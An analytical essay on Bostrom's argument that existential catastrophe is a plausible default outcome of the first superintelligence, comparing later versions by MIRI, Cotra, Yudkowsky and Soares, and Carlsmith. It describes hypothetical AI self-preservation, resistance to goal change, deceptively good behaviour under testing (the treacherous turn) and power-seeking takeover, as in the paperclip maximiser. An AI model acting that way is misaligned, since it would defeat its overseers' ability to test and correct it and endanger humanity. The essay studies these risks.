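# The argument that existential catastrophe is the default outcome of the first superintelligence

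## The argument and the terms it uses

A superintelligence is an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, then director of the Future of Humanity Institute at the University of Oxford, made an influential argument for fearing the first one in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). Chapter 8, "Is the default outcome doom?", opens by combining three claims he had defended in earlier chapters: the first superintelligence might gain enough of a lead to control the future, its goals might be nothing like human goals, and almost any goals would give it reason to gather resources and remove threats. He uses them to outline a case that existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or some comparably permanent loss, is a plausible default outcome (pp. 115–116).

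The argument is conditional. Bostrom asks what would follow if somebody built a superintelligence, and he says in his preface that no part of the argument depends on a breakthrough in artificial intelligence being near or on anybody's ability to predict the date.

### The terms

Bostrom's tentative definition of superintelligence leaves open how the system works and whether it has conscious experience. Its abilities must be broad, so the chess program Deep Fritz, which is good only at chess, does not qualify. A system that far outdid the best human scientists, strategists, programmers and negotiators at their own work would. He uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, which does not include kindness or good judgement about what is worth wanting. Some philosophers call an agent "rational" only if it also has that judgement. Bostrom does not object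 to this usage, since an agent that is not rational in their sense could still have a very large effect on the world.

A *final goal* is something an agent values for its own sake, and an *instrumental goal* is something it pursues because doing so helps achieve a final goal. Bostrom's example of an instrumental goal is filing a tax return. Hardly anyone cares about tax returns for their own sake, but filing one avoids trouble that would interfere with things people do care about. Survival is both kinds of goal for most people, who value it for its own sake and also need to be alive to achieve their other goals. An artificial agent might pursue survival only as an instrumental goal.

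Two further terms describe power. A *decisive strategic advantage* is a lead in technology and other resources large enough to permit complete world domination. An agent that could disable every rival's weapons and laboratories at will would have one. A *singleton* is a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top. A singleton can be good or bad; Bostrom's examples include a world democracy, a tyranny, a dominant AI and a set of global norms with effective enforcement. An agent with a decisive strategic advantage could choose whether to use it to form a singleton.

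Bostrom uses *existential catastrophe* to mean any event that ends intelligent life originating on Earth, or that permanently and drastically destroys its potential for desirable development. In a note to chapter 8 he adds cases where humanity survives in some highly suboptimal state. One example would be a regime that kept people alive for ever in conditions they could neither improve nor escape. Betz's formal reconstruction of the argument, *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"* (2017), uses the term more narrowly, to mean the extinction of human civilisation. Under Bostrom's definition, a machine built on Earth would itself seem to be intelligent life originating on Earth, so if it killed everyone and carried on, intelligent life would not have ended. The event would count as an existential catastrophe because it destroyed the potential for desirable development, so the definition depends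 partly on a judgement about value.

*Value-loading* means giving an AI system the final goals its makers intend, by design or by training. Bostrom compares two programming tasks to show why this might be hard. It is easy to program a computer to measure how many digits of pi it has calculated and stored, but nobody knows how to program one to measure reliably how far a state of affairs realises human flourishing or global justice. A system is *misaligned* if its goals differ from those its makers intended, and the difference can range from a slight skew to a goal that humans would find pointless.

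### The argument as Bostrom states it

Put in order, with his own qualifiers kept, the passage runs as follows.

1. The first superintelligence "might obtain a decisive strategic advantage". It would then be in a position to form a singleton and shape the future, and what happened afterwards would depend on its motivations. This is the first-mover thesis.
2. According to the orthogonality thesis, more or less any level of intelligence can in principle go together with more or less any final goal. Nobody can therefore "blithely assume" that a superintelligence would share the values people associate with wisdom, such as benevolence, humility or scientific curiosity. Without a special effort by its makers, the first one "may have some such random or reductionistic final goal" as calculating the decimals of pi.
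3. According to the instrumental convergence thesis, some instrumental goals serve a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so a broad range of intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. An agent devoted to pi would have reason, "in many situations", to acquire unlimited physical resources and, if possible, to eliminate threats to itself and its goals.
4. Taken together, these points indicate that the first superintelligence "may" shape the future, "could easily have non-anthropomorphic final goals" (goals unlike any human being's), and "would likely have instrumental reasons to pursue open-ended resource acquisition".
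5. Human beings consist of useful resources, "conveniently located atoms" among them, and they depend on many more local resources for their survival and flourishing.
6. So "the outcome could easily be one in which humanity quickly becomes extinct".

Bostrom states the broader conclusion at the start of the passage, where he refers to "the outlines of an argument for fearing that a plausible default outcome" of creating machine superintelligence is existential catastrophe. The last numbered step is only about extinction and does not contain the word "default".

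The qualifiers differ from step to step. "May" marks a possibility, "could easily" is stronger but weaker than "probably", and only the claim about resources gets a "likely". At the start of the chapter, Bostrom writes that the first superintelligence "might well" get a decisive strategic advantage, which is a little more confident than the plain "might" a few lines later. He writes that human beings "might" be threats to such an agent and "certainly" are physical resources. It is fair to hold him to this wording because he says in the preface that he placed each qualifier "carefully and deliberately". He also says there that many of the book's points are probably wrong.

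Much of the passage in chapter 8 comes from the conclusion of *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom 2012), the paper that introduced the orthogonality and instrumental convergence theses, but some of the wording is stronger. Bostrom wrote in the paper that the instrumental convergence thesis "suggests" that nobody can assume a pi-calculating superintelligence would leave human interests alone, and he changed this to "entails" in the book. He also wrote that it is "probably technically easier" to build a superintelligence that cares only about pi than one with humane values, which became "in fact technically a lot easier" in the book two years later. The second change matters more because the orthogonality thesis is a claim about which agents are possible, and Bostrom notes in the paper that it does not make any particular goal easy to install. Expecting a strange goal, rather than merely admitting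 that one is possible, therefore requires a further reason, and technical ease is one such reason. Bostrom argues that a programmer in a hurry to get an AI working would choose a goal that is simple to code and simple to learn.

Bostrom attaches no probability to any step in the passage. In chapter 1, he says only that he finds extremely good and extremely bad outcomes somewhat more likely, and middling ones less likely, than did the respondents to a survey of expert opinion. The word "default" can also express much more confidence than he does. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that has long warned about advanced AI, calls human extinction "the default outcome" if governments do not halt development, without the qualifier "plausible". Bostrom also omits "plausible" at the start of chapter 9, but in a sentence that begins with "if".

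### The paperclip maximiser

The best-known illustration of the argument is an AI that makes paperclips. Bostrom uses it in several places, most fully on pages 123 and 124. A factory owner installs an AI to manage production and gives it the final goal of making as many paperclips as possible. While the system is weak, it orders wire and schedules the machines, and the owner is pleased.

If the system becomes the first superintelligence and nothing else comes close to it, then by the first-mover thesis it may gain a decisive strategic advantage. With that advantage, its next actions would depend on its values, because nobody could overrule it.

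The system still values paperclips. Greater intelligence has made it better at getting them, and by the orthogonality thesis, it need not have changed the system's goal. The system may understand that the owner wanted a profitable stationery business and would be horrified by anything more. In Bostrom's account, this knowledge matters to such a system only instrumentally. It could help the system keep the owner contented while the owner could still shut it down.

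The next step is instrumental convergence. Bostrom discusses five instrumental goals, each of which helps the system make paperclips. It will make more of them if it continues to exist and if nobody changes its goal. Better reasoning helps it plan, and better technology lets it make more paperclips from the same amount of matter. It also needs matter and energy, and because its goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, no amount is enough. People matter to its plan because they might interfere and because they and their surroundings are made of atoms it could use, so the argument doesn't require the system to hate them.

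The premise about resources completes the inference. People need farmland, water, breathable air and a tolerable climate, all of which depend on material that could be turned into paperclips or paperclip factories. In Bostrom's account, the system converts the Earth first and then increasingly large parts of the observable universe, so humanity goes extinct early in the process.

A system like this need not always be hostile. Bostrom allows in the 2012 paper that serving people might sometimes be the best way to achieve a goal unrelated to human welfare, as it would be for a paperclip AI that still depended on human workers and power stations. The system would stop cooperating as soon as it expected to get more of what it valued by destroying humanity.

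Bostrom argues that asking for fewer paperclips, such as at least one million, does not solve the problem if the system is an *expected utility maximiser*, an agent that always picks the option with the highest probability-weighted value by its own ranking of outcomes. If success is worth 1 and failure 0, and the agent assigns probability *p* to having already succeeded, then stopping has an expected value of *p*. A sensible agent never sets *p* at exactly 1, since its sensors or memory might be faulty. Making a few more paperclips raises the probability by a tiny amount *e*, for an expected value of *p* + *e*. If the agent's ranking includes no penalty for the extra work, continuing is better than stopping, and the agent faces the same choice after each addition.

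An agent asked to make exactly one million paperclips has no reason to make more, but it still has reason to recount them, inspect each one against the specifications, and build more computers to work out what might have gone wrong. A target range of 999,000 to 1,001,000 has the same defect. Bostrom also considers changing how the agent decides, so that it accepts the first plan it finds with at least a 95% chance of success. But that plan could be the one that maximises the probability of success, which would include building factories across the galaxy.

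These results depend on assumptions that Bostrom partly spells out. They do not hold if the goal penalises wide-ranging effects on the world, or if the agent has some special kind of motivation system. He claims that it is much easier to convince oneself that one has found a fix than to find one, not that no fix exists. The original story is only an illustration. It stipulates the goal, the maximising and the unopposed power, so it is not evidence of how likely a real project would be to produce all three.

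### Two objections Bostrom expects

Bostrom immediately acknowledges that the reasoning leaves some questions open. He grants that it might seem hard to believe that a project would release an AI without strong grounds for trusting it, or that wider society would let such a reckless project continue. The rest of the chapter discusses two objections that are more specific.

One objection is that testing would reveal the danger. The makers could keep the system in a closed environment, watch how it behaves, and release it only after a long record of cooperation. Bostrom replies that a dangerous system clever enough to understand its situation would also behave well under test, a possibility he calls the treacherous turn. The other objection is that the makers would simply choose benevolent goals, since nobody sane would want a paperclip maximiser. Bostrom replies that goals that sound benevolent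 can be disastrous when fulfilled literally. Both objections are compatible with the three theses, but they give reasons to think that people would notice the danger, or design it away, before the catastrophe.

Several questions stand between the theses and the conclusion:

- Is "default" a claim about how probable catastrophe is, or about what happens if nobody takes special precautions?
- Do premises qualified by "may" and "could easily" support the conclusion on their own, or does the inference need further assumptions?
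- Which final goals, out of all the possible ones, would the first superintelligence probably have?
- Would an agent with those goals seek power and resources without limit?
- Could one system get so far ahead that neither its makers, its rivals nor any government could stop it?
- If it took control, would the result be extinction, some other permanent loss, or a future that people could accept?
- Can makers load the right values into a system, and know that they have done so, while they are still able to correct it?

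## What "default" means in the argument

The word "default" appears in the title of chapter 8 and in the conclusion, but Bostrom does not define it there. In software, a default is the setting that applies unless somebody changes it, and in ordinary speech the word can also mean whatever usually happens. Writers on superintelligence have used "default", or an equivalent phrase, to make at least five different claims.

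- Catastrophe is what happens if value-loading fails or nobody attempts it. Bostrom's wording is "absent a special effort".
- Catastrophe is what happens if present methods and policies continue. MIRI's *The Problem* (2025) calls extinction the default outcome if governments do not step in to halt development.
- Catastrophe is the most probable outcome, all things considered. The online magazine Quillette (2024) summarised Bostrom's view this way: "The default outcome is (very likely) doom."
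- Catastrophe is what we should presume until something defeats the presumption. The philosopher David Chalmers used the phrase "absent defeaters" in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010), although he applied it to the arrival of superintelligence and not to catastrophe.
- Catastrophe is what most possible final goals would lead to. In chapter 7, Bostrom writes that "an extremely wide range of possible final goals" would give an unopposed superintelligence reason to acquire resources without limit.

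Catastrophe could be the default in some of these senses and not in others. Suppose most of the goals a superintelligence could have were deadly, but engineers could reliably give it a safe one. Catastrophe would then be the default in the sense that most possible goals lead to it, but it would also be very unlikely.

### What the 2014 text supports

The book mostly supports reading "default" as a claim about what happens without successful value-loading. After concluding that extinction is the default outcome, Bostrom leaves open, among other questions, whether a project could stop its system from gaining a decisive strategic advantage, and whether it could shape the system's values so that people would find the result satisfactory. He therefore states the conclusion before he has considered the main ways of preventing it. Chapter 9 then opens with a search for countermeasures and asks whether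 there is some way to "avoid the default outcome". Together with "absent a special effort", that phrase points fairly clearly to a conditional claim, although it wouldn't be enough by itself, since people also try to avoid outcomes they think probable.

The condition "absent a special effort" should be revised, because it describes a project that does not try, while much of chapter 8 is about projects that try and fail. In one of Bostrom's examples, the makers give a system the goal of making people smile, and it paralyses human facial muscles into permanent smiles. When the makers forbid it to interfere directly with the muscles, it stimulates the part of the brain that controls them. Any real project would also put some work into getting its system to do what its makers want, so a claim about projects that make no effort would apply to almost none of them. The argument is more interesting,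 and closer to the rest of the chapter, if the condition is that value-loading does not succeed.

The book also includes the claim about most possible goals, but as a premise that helps explain why a system would be dangerous if its makers had failed to give it the right goals. But counting possible goals does not show how likely a real project is to produce each one.

Bostrom comes closest to a forecast in his story about the treacherous turn. Over several decades, automated cars and military robots become safer as they become smarter. Critics who predicted disaster have been wrong many times. Large industries depend on further progress, prestigious scientists have built careers on it, and researchers perform "safety rituals" that do not slow anything down. When a team tests a system that could become superintelligent, the results are excellent and the team goes ahead. The story gives reasons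 to think that competent people might miss a failure of value-loading. But Bostrom doesn't estimate how likely this scenario is, and he ends the chapter by concluding only that cases where a machine gains a decisive strategic advantage deserve "grave concern", which a plausible outcome can warrant without being more likely than not.

The other two readings have less support. Bostrom can't mean what present methods would produce, as later authors do, because in 2014 nobody had a method that looked likely to produce a superintelligence. His preface does use "default" in roughly the sense of a presumption, but for the opposite opinion. The "default view" there, which he also calls the null hypothesis, is that people can safely ignore superintelligence for now, and he thinks it is substantially worse than his own.

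### Conditional risk and total risk

A simple calculation shows how far apart the conditional claim and the forecast can be. Let *s* be the probability that value-loading succeeds, given that somebody builds a superintelligence. Suppose that catastrophe has a probability of 0.9 if value-loading fails and 0.02 if it succeeds. These numbers are only illustrative. The total risk is

(1 − *s*)(0.9) + *s*(0.02) = 0.9 − 0.88*s*.

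| Probability that value-loading succeeds | Risk through failure | Risk despite success | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.81 | 0.002 | about 0.81 |
| 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.01 | 0.46 |
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.018 | about 0.11 |
| 0.99 | 0.009 | about 0.02 | about 0.03 |

In every row, catastrophe is very likely if value-loading fails, but it is more likely than not overall only in the first row. With these numbers, the total risk passes one half when *s* falls below about 0.45, so a person can fully accept the conditional claim and still expect things to go well. Two people who put the total risk at 11% and 81% may agree about what a badly built superintelligence would do and differ only about how likely somebody is to build one badly. That likelihood depends on engineering and institutions, and it cannot be inferred from the three theses.

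Even the total in the table assumes that somebody builds a superintelligence, so it is not a forecast for the world. If the chance of that happening this century were one half, the risk from this source over the century would be about 0.41, rather than 0.81.

### What counts as success

The conditional claim is true by definition if "successful value-loading" just means value-loading that avoids catastrophe. The probability of catastrophe is then exactly 1 if value-loading fails and 0 if it succeeds, so the total risk is 1 − *s*. No discovery about intelligence, goals or resources could count against the claim, and none of the three theses would be needed to support it.

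To prevent this, success has to be defined by the system's goals, independently of what happens afterwards. One workable definition is that value-loading succeeds if, by the time nobody can correct the system, its final goals rank the outcomes it could bring about roughly as its makers would if they understood those outcomes. On this definition, value-loading could fail without causing a catastrophe, because the system might never get far enough ahead to take control, or its odd goals might leave room for people. Nor does success guarantee safety, since the makers might want something terrible or the system might make a mistake.

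The clause about understanding the outcomes is there because of cases like the paralysed smiles. If success meant only that the system had the goal its makers wrote down, the system that produced those smiles would count as a success, and a 0.02 probability of catastrophe after success would be far too low.

"Roughly" needs a stated tolerance as well. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the system's goals closely match what the makers intended, a 50% chance that they are slightly skewed, and a 20% chance that they are wildly different. Let the risk of catastrophe be 0.02, 0.2 and 0.9 in these cases, which makes the total risk about 0.29. Catastrophe follows 40% of failures on a strict standard, which counts slight skew as failure, and 90% on a lenient standard, which counts it as success. So "catastrophe is the likely result if value-loading fails" is false on the strict standard and true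 on the lenient one, though the probabilities of the three cases are the same. An author who uses the strict standard to argue that failure is nearly certain, and the lenient one to argue that failure is nearly always fatal, has counted the same difficulty twice.

### Conditions in later and earlier statements

Four years before Bostrom's book, Chalmers argued that there will be AI at the human level, that it will lead to AI more intelligent than any human, and that this will lead to AI far more intelligent still. He qualified each step with "absent defeaters". A defeater, in his sense, is anything that prevents intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems. A war, a lack of interest or a deliberate ban could do this. A lack of capacity does not count as a defeater, which keeps the argument from being empty. If machines turned out to be unable to design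 better machines, one of his premises would be false.

Somebody could argue similarly about catastrophe, with successful value-loading as the obvious defeater. This would be close to the conditional claim, but it would also place a burden of proof on anybody who expected a good outcome. I doubt that the three theses alone can justify that burden. A presumption is reasonable when we know nothing else about the case, but here we would at least know that the makers were trying to build something they wanted.

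Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, put her condition in the title of a 2022 essay, *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover*. She assumed that companies race to build powerful systems, that they can get there by training one model on many kinds of task with human feedback, and that their safety work is naive, meaning that they correct bad behaviour when they see it in ordinary use but do little aimed specifically at preventing a takeover. Her condition is more exact than "absent a special effort" because it describes the effort the companies do make. Her conclusion applies only if all three assumptions hold, and she presented it as a reason to work on countermeasures.

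MIRI states two conditions, one technical and one political. It expects human extinction if researchers build superintelligence while their methods and their grasp of the problem are still much like those of 2025. Separately, MIRI's research leadership puts the probability of extinction at "upward of 90%" if there is no aggressive policy response in the near term. One condition could hold without the other, since governments might do nothing while researchers discovered much better methods. MIRI evidently thinks this is very unlikely. It describes the odds of successfully aligning a superintelligence built in the next decade as "extraordinarily low", which amounts to a claim that *s* is close to zero. Bostrom makes no such claim in chapter 8, and this claim accounts for most of the difference between his "plausible" and MIRI's 90%.

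The 90% is the risk if governments don't act, so an overall forecast would also need the probability that they act and the risk that remains if they do. If those were 50% and 10%, and the risk without action were exactly 90%, the overall risk would be 50%. MIRI gives neither figure, but it maintains that an aggressive enough policy response can avert catastrophe.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, and Nate Soares, its president, make the same kind of claim with less hedging in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that if anyone, anywhere, builds a superintelligence with "anything remotely like current techniques" and anything like the present understanding of AI, everyone on Earth will die. The title leaves out the condition about techniques. That condition is also loose enough that the thesis could again become true by definition. If a project built a superintelligence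 and people survived, a defender could reply that its techniques must not have been remotely like current ones. To rule out that reply, Yudkowsky and Soares would need to say in advance which improvements would be large enough to exempt a project from the thesis.

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, remarks that Yudkowsky and Soares seem to favour building superintelligence eventually, after a very long delay. If he is right, even Yudkowsky and Soares, who make the bluntest version of the argument, do not think superintelligence is deadly no matter how people build it.

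### How Bostrom treats the risk in 2026

In the 2026 working paper, Bostrom uses "default" for the circumstances people live in without superintelligence, and for the date it would launch if nobody sped up or paused development. He does not call catastrophe the default. He considers life without superintelligence deadly, since about 170,000 people die every day, and he answers the claim that everyone dies if anyone builds it by saying that everyone also dies if nobody does.

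The paper is about the best time to launch, judged only by the interests of people who are already alive. Bostrom gives no estimate of the risk. He treats it as a parameter and tries values from 1% to 99%. In his simplest model, people have on average 40 years left to live without superintelligence and 1,400 years with it, unless it kills everybody at once. If *x* is the probability that it does, launching raises life expectancy when

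(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds when *x* is below about 97%. This figure is a break-even point under his assumptions and says nothing about how large the risk actually is.

His next model lets the risk fall as safety research advances. If the risk starts at *p* and falls by a fraction *g* each year, it is *p*(1 − *g*)^*t* after *t* years. With a starting risk of 50% and progress of 5% a year, it would be about 30% after ten years. But people die during the wait, and for these values Bostrom's formula gives an optimal delay of just under nine years, when the risk would be about 32%. He later adds discounting, risk aversion and safety testing, and warns that the analysis does not on its own support any particular policy. The risk in these models depends on when people launch and what they have learned by then, which fits a conditional reading of the 2014 argument better than a fixed prediction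 of doom.

Bostrom also writes that it is "far from certain" that everybody would die if somebody deployed a misaligned superintelligence. He adds that, under his assumptions, the tolerable probability of misalignment could plausibly be as high as 100%. In the illustrative numbers above, if value-loading were certain to fail and failure killed everyone with probability 0.9, the total probability of everyone dying would be 90%, still below his 97% threshold.

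None of this amounts to withdrawing the earlier argument. The 2026 models count deaths among existing people, while an existential catastrophe can leave people alive. In a preface to the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom says he had planned a second analysis aimed at minimising existential risk, but set it aside because the text was growing too long and might never finish it. So we can't tell from the paper whether he still thinks existential catastrophe is a plausible default outcome. He does still write that superintelligence would bring unprecedented risks, including catastrophic misalignment.

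### Whether the word misleads

The complaint against "default" is that it makes a conditional claim look like a forecast. Writers usually state the condition, but others can repeat the word without it, and a reader who sees "the default outcome is doom" will naturally take it to mean that doom will probably happen. For example, Bostrom wrote that the first superintelligence "might" obtain a decisive strategic advantage, but the summary in Quillette has "will". He called catastrophe "a plausible default outcome", and the summary adds "very likely". It also explains "orthogonal" as "at variance with", although the orthogonality thesis is that goals and intelligence can vary independently, not that a superintelligence's goals would oppose ours. Together, these small changes turn an argument for taking precautions into a prediction that precautions will fail.

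I think the complaint about wording is fair, but it doesn't show that the conditional claim is the wrong one to make. People deciding whether to take a precaution need to know what would happen without it. Rabies kills almost everyone who develops symptoms, but prompt vaccination after a bite nearly always prevents it. A doctor who tells a bitten patient that rabies is fatal is describing what happens without the vaccine, not predicting that the patient will die. The patient would be foolish to skip the vaccine on the grounds that most treated people survive.

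The same holds in the numerical example. Raising *s* by 0.05 lowers the total risk by 4.4 percentage points whether *s* starts at 0.1 or at 0.9, so an optimist and a pessimist have the same reason to want the improvement. A forecast that already assumes people will take precautions could do harm. If warnings led to so much safety work that *s* reached 0.9, the forecast would fall to 11%, and anyone who stopped the work because of that lower figure would push the risk back up. People also could not learn the true rate from experience. Bostrom points out that a failure which causes an existential catastrophe leaves no opportunity to try again, so the number of such failures will be zero or one.

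But this defence covers only some decisions. The conditional claim justifies work on value-loading, provided that the work has some chance of raising *s* and does not use too many resources. Whether anyone should build a superintelligence at all, or whether governments should ban it, also depends on the total risk and on what would be lost by waiting. MIRI wants governments to halt development because it thinks that *s* is close to zero under current methods and that researchers have no realistic way to raise it in time. Somebody who accepted all of chapter 8 but put *s* at 0.9 could reasonably oppose a permanent ban, but would still have to explain why an 11% risk of existential catastrophe was worth taking.

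## Whether the three premises entail the conclusion

Premises entail a conclusion when the conclusion must be true if all of them are. Somebody could accept all three of Bostrom's theses and still deny that catastrophe follows from them. The theses come close to establishing that the first superintelligence could cause an existential catastrophe, but showing that it will, or probably will, requires further premises.

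### The argument in numbered form

In brief, the inference runs from four premises to two conclusions:

- **P1** (first-mover thesis). The first superintelligence might gain a decisive strategic advantage and so shape the future.
- **P2** (orthogonality). Almost any final goal is possible in principle at almost any level of intelligence.
- **P3** (instrumental convergence). Many intelligent agents are likely to acquire resources and remove threats.
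- **P4.** Human beings consist of useful resources and depend on many others to survive.
- **C1** (from P1, P2 and P3). The first superintelligence may shape the future, could easily have goals unlike any human being's, and would likely have instrumental reasons to acquire resources without limit.
- **C2** (from C1 and P4). Humanity could easily become extinct.

C1 is stronger than its premises. P2 would still be true if only one superintelligence in a million had a strange goal, so the phrase "could easily" in C1 also depends on Bostrom's separate claim about technical ease, which does not follow from the three theses.

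There is another gap between C1 and C2. Bostrom hedges each of the three claims in C1 separately, but extinction requires all three to be true of the same system. Two outcomes may each be possible without being possible together, such as heads and tails on a single coin toss. Suppose that the first superintelligence has a 50% chance of gaining a decisive strategic advantage, a 40% chance of having goals unlike ours, and an 80% chance of having reason to acquire resources without limit. The chance of all three is 16% if they are independent, but could otherwise be anywhere from 0 to 40%. It would be close to zero if, for example, only extremely careful projects could get far enough ahead, and such projects always gave their systems humane goals.

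In the paperclip story, a single system has the power, the strange goal and the drive to acquire resources. If that story is possible, the three can occur together, which justifies "could" but not "easily".

C1 is also only about what the system has reason to do, while C2 is about what happens. Most people have an instrumental reason to steal from a rich neighbour, since money helps with nearly everything, but most have stronger reasons not to. The argument therefore needs to assume that nothing else the system cares about outweighs its reason to act, and that nobody stops the system from acting.

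### Two reconstructions with stronger premises

Betz and Benthall both made the argument stronger when they set it out formally. Betz drew an argument map, in which arrows show which claims support which. Benthall listed Bostrom's main claims as propositions in *Don't Fear the Reaper* (2015) to refute the argument.

| Step | Bostrom | Betz | Benthall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power | The first superintelligence might gain a decisive strategic advantage | A superintelligence early in its development has the means to control any resource on Earth, people included | A system with enough of a lead in intelligence will have a decisive strategic advantage |
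| Final goals | Almost any goal is possible in principle | Cognitive abilities are largely independent of final goals | A machine's goals are unlikely to align with human values |
| Instrumental goals | Many agents are likely to seek resources | All superintelligent systems are likely to seek as many physical resources as possible | Any intelligent system will seek to increase its own intelligence |
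| Conclusion | Extinction could easily follow | Catastrophe is a plausible default outcome | Artificial intelligence poses a great risk |

Betz replaces the first-mover thesis with a premise about power, which he labels "Superpower", and drops Bostrom's "might" and the comparison with rivals. He also extends instrumental convergence from many agents to all superintelligent systems, "no matter what their final goals". These changes let him say that a superintelligence is likely to bring every resource on Earth under its control. But he adds that it would reduce humans to mere means to goals unlike their own. His only premise about final goals is that they are largely independent of ability, which does not make any particular goal likely. He then states his main conclusion with Bostrom's "plausible", so it is weaker than the step that supports it. None of this makes his map a bad one, because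 its arrows stand for support and he does not claim that the support is deductive.

Benthall's sixth proposition, that a machine intelligence is unlikely to have goals aligned with human values, is the premise that Bostrom's outline most obviously needs. Unlike the orthogonality thesis, it is a claim about probability. According to Benthall, Bostrom illustrates it with many dystopian scenarios. But Benthall applies instrumental convergence only to self-improvement and has no premise about people being made of resources or depending on them. His version therefore explains how a system would come to dominate the world better than it explains why people would die.

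Benthall's own objection is to the premises about power. In Bostrom's model, intelligence grows at a rate equal to the effort that goes into improving it divided by "recalcitrance", the system's resistance to improvement. If effort rises in proportion to intelligence and resistance stays constant, growth is exponential. Benthall lets resistance rise too. If *I* is intelligence and *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* are positive constants, the rate of growth is

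(*aI* + *b*) / (*cI* + *d*),

which approaches the constant *a*/*c* as *I* becomes large. Intelligence would then grow steadily and would not explode. Resistance might rise in this way because a system would find the easy improvements first.

He supports this with an analysis of prediction, which he takes to be an essential part of intelligence. A system can predict better by calculating more accurately, calculating faster, starting from better assumptions, or gathering better data. Accuracy has a limit, and so does speed on any given hardware. A system can't intelligently choose better starting assumptions except by learning from data, and to get data it has to interact with the outside world. Benthall concludes that a system can't improve its predictions much by modifying itself alone, although he grants that this doesn't rule out an intelligence explosion. Steady growth could still be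 fast enough to leave every rival behind, and the limits might be far above human performance. Even if he is right, his argument is a reason to doubt P1 and doesn't affect what follows from it.

### A superintelligence that uses its power well

The simplest way to show that premises do not entail a conclusion is to describe a countermodel, a case where the premises are all true and the conclusion is false.

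Suppose the first superintelligence gains a decisive strategic advantage, and its final goal is human flourishing, roughly as people would understand it after long reflection. It disables the world's nuclear weapons and shuts down rival projects that might produce something worse. It mines the asteroids and collects a large share of the Sun's energy. It uses these resources for medicine, housing, repairing damaged land and whatever else people turn out to want, including control over their own government. Nobody dies because of it, and humanity keeps its chance of a good future.

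All four premises are true in this story. The system got its lead and used it to shape the future, as P1 allows. P2 is about which agents are possible, and a superintelligence devoted to paperclips is possible even if nobody builds one. The system fits P3, since it acquired resources and removed threats in order to achieve its goal. People are still made of useful atoms, as in P4, but the system values those atoms more where they are. Yet there is no catastrophe, so the premises do not entail one. The story is also consistent with Betz's stronger premises about power and resources, because the system could control everything on Earth for people's benefit.

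The same case can test the word "probably". Let *q* be the probability that the first superintelligence has benevolent goals like these, and suppose that such a system never causes a catastrophe. The probability of catastrophe is then at most 1 − *q*. None of the three theses limits how high *q* can be. If *q* were 0.95, the probability of catastrophe would be at most 5%, and if it were 0.999, it would be odd to say even that catastrophe "could easily" happen. Benthall's sixth proposition implies that *q* is low, so it adds substantially to Bostrom's theses.

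A defender could fairly reply that this countermodel assumes successful value-loading, while Bostrom's conclusion, on the conditional reading of "default", is about what happens when value-loading fails. But even if we add failure as a premise, catastrophe does not follow. The makers might want a benevolent system and get one that cares mainly about proving theorems and slightly about people. It might turn most of the solar system into computers but leave the Earth its sunlight and inhabitants, because losing a little computing power matters less to it than their deaths would. Value-loading would have failed badly and the system would have acquired vast resources, but humanity might still have a future worth wanting.

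### What a probable conclusion needs

Catastrophe is probable only if five further claims about the first superintelligence are probably all true. Each could be false even if all three premises were true.

- **It is a goal-directed agent.** A system that answered questions brilliantly and pursued nothing might satisfy Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, and the instrumental convergence thesis would not apply to it.
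- **Its goals probably differ enough from ours.** They do not in the story of the benevolent system.
- **It pursues power to a degree that is incompatible with human control or survival.** A system might want more computers and be content with a few.
- **It succeeds.** According to P1 it "might" gain a decisive strategic advantage, which leaves room for people or other systems to stop it.
- **The result is an existential catastrophe.** People might lose control and still have a good future, or whatever replaced them might be of great value.

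Each thesis makes one of these claims easier to believe but doesn't make it probable. P2 blocks one objection to the second claim, namely that great intelligence would bring good values with it. P3 supports the third claim, and P1 supports the fourth.

It may also be unlikely that all five claims are true, even if each one is probable. If each has a 60% chance of being true, given the ones before it, the chance that all five are true is about 8%. For the conclusion to be as likely as not, the claims would need to average about 87%. So it isn't enough to argue that each claim is more likely than not, which is roughly what a reader takes away from a persuasive chapter on each.

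### Carlsmith's six premises

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith 2021) is the leading attempt to supply the missing steps. Its argument is about "APS" systems, which have advanced capabilities, make and carry out plans, and are strategically aware. A system has advanced capabilities if it outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring significant power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. It is strategically aware if it understands reasonably well what it would gain by having power over people.

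This requirement is weaker than superintelligence. Carlsmith's argument also does not require one system to dominate the world, since he counts the combined effects of many, and it does not rely on expected utility maximisers. He gave each premise a credence, or degree of belief, assuming the earlier premises were true. The figures below are his from April 2021.

| Premise, by 2070 | Credence | Running product |
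|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. It is much harder to build ones that would not seek power in unintended ways than ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Some deployed systems do seek power in unintended ways, causing more than $1 trillion of damage altogether | 65% | 14% |
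| 5. This grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

If all six of Carlsmith's premises are true, a catastrophe has occurred, so the argument has no logical gap. The uncertainty in Bostrom's inference is now in the premises, which people can dispute one at a time. Planning and strategic awareness cover the claim about agency. Premises 3 and 4 cover goals and the pursuit of power, premise 5 covers whether that pursuit succeeds, and premise 6 covers the value of the result. The orthogonality thesis is not one of the premises. Carlsmith says in a note that it concerns only what is possible in principle, so intelligence and certain goals could still be strongly correlated in practice.

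The probability that several premises are all true equals the probability of the first, times the probability of the second given the first, and so on. Multiplying the six figures is therefore exact as long as each one is conditional on all the premises before it, even if the premises are not independent.

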